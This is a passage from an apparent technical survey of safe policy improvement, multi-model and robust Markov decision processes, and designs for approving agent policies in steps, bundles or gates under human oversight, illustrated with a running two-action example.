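However, the method wouldn't necessarily accept a and b. It uses the same model for the new policy and the baseline, but it limits the error for each state and action separately, so its set of models is rectangular. If those limits allowed a and b to lose 1 each, the pair could be worth −2.

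### Keeping the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, point out a weakness in this algorithm. If the baseline takes each available action some of the time, as it did in all their experiments, then assuming no error for the baseline's actions means assuming no error for any action.

Their own objective is to find the policy that does best in the estimated model, among those that fall short of the baseline by no more than a small amount ζ under every model in the set. One way to guarantee this is to collect enough data about every action in every state. For example, with 25 states, four actions, total rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.95, a ζ of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 8.2 million observations of each action in each state.

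The algorithm avoids this by setting a lower threshold. When an action appears in the data fewer times than the threshold, the agent takes that action exactly as often as the baseline does. It then uses the estimated model to optimise everything else. A lower threshold allows more changes from the baseline but weakens the guarantee.

Laroche and colleagues repeated their experiments 100,000 times in small simulated worlds, with a new random dataset each time. Their algorithms beat the existing ones on average and in the worst runs. One variant could take rarely observed actions less often than the baseline did. It lacked the theoretical guarantee but was even safer in most of the tests.

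The algorithm gives a guarantee about the whole policy by applying a kind of inertia at each step. It would therefore miss the gain from a and b if both were rarely observed and the baseline took neither. Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't always find the best policy that meets their condition.

More recent work extends the method to larger problems. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) let an agent keep learning while it acts, and prove that its policy keeps improving if each update stays close enough to the current policy. Each new policy becomes the baseline for the next, much as each accepted trade becomes the new status quo for Bewley's agent. Their algorithm matched or beat strong alternatives on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. The amount of data required is still a problem, and *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) tries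 to reduce it by exploiting structure in the parameters.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds similar inertia in one-off decisions about who should receive a treatment. Hidden factors may have influenced who was treated in the past, so the data give only a range for the treatment's effect on people with given characteristics. The policy with the largest guaranteed improvement keeps the baseline decision for anyone whose range includes zero.

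### One policy for several models

Another approach starts from a short list of complete models. In *Multi-model Markov decision processes*, Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2021) give each model a weight and look for the single policy with the highest weighted average value. This method doesn't require the models to agree. With equal weights, taking a alone beats doing nothing because it is worth 1 on average, even though it loses 1 under model 1.

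The main application is preventive treatment for blood pressure and cholesterol, where published models of cardiovascular risk conflict. If one widely used model was right, treating men according to the main alternative lost 19% of the health benefit that the best policy would have achieved, while the compromise policy lost only 2%. This is a good reason to consider several models, but it doesn't show that any particular weights are right.

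Finding the best compromise policy for all the models is NP-hard, even if the policy depends only on the current state and time, although each model would be easy to solve separately. *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models* (Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that first lets each model have its own policy, then gradually requires these policies to match. On test problems about machine maintenance, this was much faster than general integer programming. The paper also found that considering several models mattered more when the models differed more.

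An earlier approximate method worked backwards from the last decision and used the models' original weights throughout. This ignored the fact that reaching a state is evidence for the models under which the agent was likely to reach it. In *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, Su and Petrik (2024) give an algorithm that adjusts the weights to reflect this evidence. They prove that it never does worse than the earlier method, and it did substantially better on several benchmarks.

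Other recent work doesn't use weights. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025) look for the policy with the highest worst-case reward when experts disagree about the model and the agent can't fully observe the state. They give exact and approximate algorithms. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) examines whether a single strategy can reach its goal with at least a given probability in every environment. This requirement is also a form of unanimity, but with a fixed target instead of a baseline.

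### When working backwards is enough

Robust dynamic programming is much faster, but it relies on rectangularity. The agent applies Γ-maximin backwards, calculating the value V of each state s from the values of the states that might follow:

V(s) = max over actions x of min over p in P(s, x) of Σ p(s′)[r(s, x, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here P(s, x) is the set of possible probability distributions for the next state s′, r is the reward and γ discounts later rewards. The formula takes the minimum separately for each state and action, which is valid only if the set of models is rectangular, meaning that the probabilities for each state and action can be chosen independently of the others.

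In the example, the backward calculation gives the wrong answer if one model governs both steps. Taking both a and b then has a lowest value of 2, but the calculation counts only the rewards still to come. At the second step, it therefore gives b a lowest value of −1 and rejects it. It then rejects a for the same reason and returns 0.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows how rectangularity makes efficient algorithms possible, and also covers sets that aren't rectangular. Steimle and colleagues warn that rectangular sets can lead to overly cautious policies, because the agent must allow for every parameter taking its worst value at once.

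For a designer, it matters whether the agent has to find a good policy or only check one. With a finite list of models, checking is fairly easy, since the agent can compare the new policy's value with the baseline's under each model. With a continuous set, even checking can be hard. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that evaluating a policy over an infinite horizon is NP-hard when the set isn't rectangular. So the assumption that the set isn't rectangular, which lets the agent benefit from a and b, can also make its calculations intractable.

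### The costs of approving a policy once

A policy approved in advance may be out of date before the agent finishes carrying it out. New evidence causes little trouble if it only rules out models. Suppose that after a, the agent learns that model 1 is wrong. Dropping b is better under model 2, so the agent drops it and ends up with 3. If it had expected this evidence, it could have started with a better policy, which is to take a and then take b only if model 1 turns out to be right. That policy is worth 2 under model 1 and 3 under model 2.

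An unexpected new model causes a more serious problem. Suppose that after a, the agent starts to take seriously a third model under which b loses 4. Dropping b is now worth −3, 1 and 4 under the three models. Since dropping b isn't better under all three, the agent carries on and risks the larger loss. The inertia that kept it from abandoning the plan halfway also keeps it from reconsidering when it has a good reason to.

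Fewer approvals also give human overseers fewer chances to intervene. An overseer who reviews every step might notice that b has become dangerous. But if the overseer also requires every step to be an improvement on its own, this brings back the step-level test. Worse, the agent may already have taken a if it didn't foresee that the overseer would refuse b. The overseer could instead check at each step whether the agent is still following the approved policy and whether the assumptions behind the approval still hold.

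Long policies are also hard to evaluate because prediction errors accumulate. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, study agents that plan with a learned model of the world. Suppose the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1 per step, and its model gets the probability of any next event wrong by at most ε. With H steps left, their bound on the error in an action's predicted value is

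½H(H − 1)ε.

If ε is 0.01, the bound is 0.45 for a policy of 10 steps and 49.5 for one of 100 steps. The longer policy can earn at most 100, so the possible error is about half of that maximum.

An agent that uses simple error bounds can also miss a hedge. Suppose its learned model is the average of models 1 and 2. It predicts a gain of 1 from each of the two steps, and each prediction could be wrong by 2. If the agent adds these errors, it can guarantee an expected value of only 2 − 4 = −2 for the pair. But if the same model governs both steps, the errors cancel and the pair is certain to have an expected value of 2. A test that adds errors across steps therefore treats the set of models as rectangular even when it isn't.

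### Bundles, gates and portfolios

One compromise is to approve steps in bundles. If the steps arrive in the order a, b, a, b, the agent can approve two at a time. Each pair is worth 2 under both models, and an overseer can stop the agent after either pair without leaving it with half a hedge. If the order is a, a, b, b, bundles of two fail, because the first is worth −2 under model 1 and the second is worth −2 under model 2. The first three steps pass as a bundle, worth 1 under model 1 and 5 under model 2, but the last b then fails on its own. The agent gains 4 under both models only if it approves all four steps together. Always choosing the shortest bundle that passes can therefore lower the guaranteed gain.

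The agent could also seek new approval whenever its model set gains a member. It would then reconsider b when it adds the model under which b loses 4, but unanimity wouldn't determine what to do next. The agent would take b if the default is to continue, and would be left with a alone if the default is to stop. Whoever approves the policy should therefore also approve a default for interruptions, preferably including a way to undo a. These rules for bundles and renewed approval are proposals based on the example, without experimental results to support them.

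Zhu and colleagues have tested a related design that certifies a proposed policy if it beats a reference policy in every world the evidence allows. This is the policy-level test. But an agent that replans no longer follows the policy that passed, so they add a test for single steps. The agent takes a proposed action only if the action's predicted advantage over the reference action, assuming the agent follows the reference policy afterwards, exceeds the possible error. They prove that, under their assumptions, an agent that applies this test each time it replans does at least as well on average as the reference policy.

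The gate brings back the problem with a and b. If the reference policy is to do nothing, a followed by the reference policy is the same as a alone, so the gate blocks it. The gate lets the agent replan safely, but the agent loses the hedge.

In tests of how well language models use software tools, the method raised the average success rate of a small Llama model from 63% to 92%. Always following the world model's advice reduced the Llama model's rate to 51%. A small Qwen model improved from 74% to 92%. These results, from a preprint under review, support checking a world model's advice before acting on it. They don't show how often the gate rejects steps that would have improved the outcome if taken together.

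Zhu and colleagues also let the agent reuse the same evidence for a series of approvals. Each accepted policy becomes the next reference policy, and the guaranteed gains add up for the same reason that Bewley's accepted trades can't produce a sure loss. The guarantees hold as long as the true world is in the set that the evidence allows. If it is outside that set, all the approvals lose their guarantees at once.

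Another design, from *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), computes policies in advance for different parts of the model set and lets the agent choose among them as evidence arrives. It evaluates policies by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one for the correct model. In the example, the best policy is b alone under model 1 and a alone under model 2, each worth 3. Taking both steps has a regret of 1 under either model, the smallest worst-case regret of the four policies in the table. A portfolio containing a alone and b alone would have no regret if the agent learned which model was right before it started. If the evidence came only after a, the agent could no longer choose b alone under model 1, and taking both steps would again be the safer choice.
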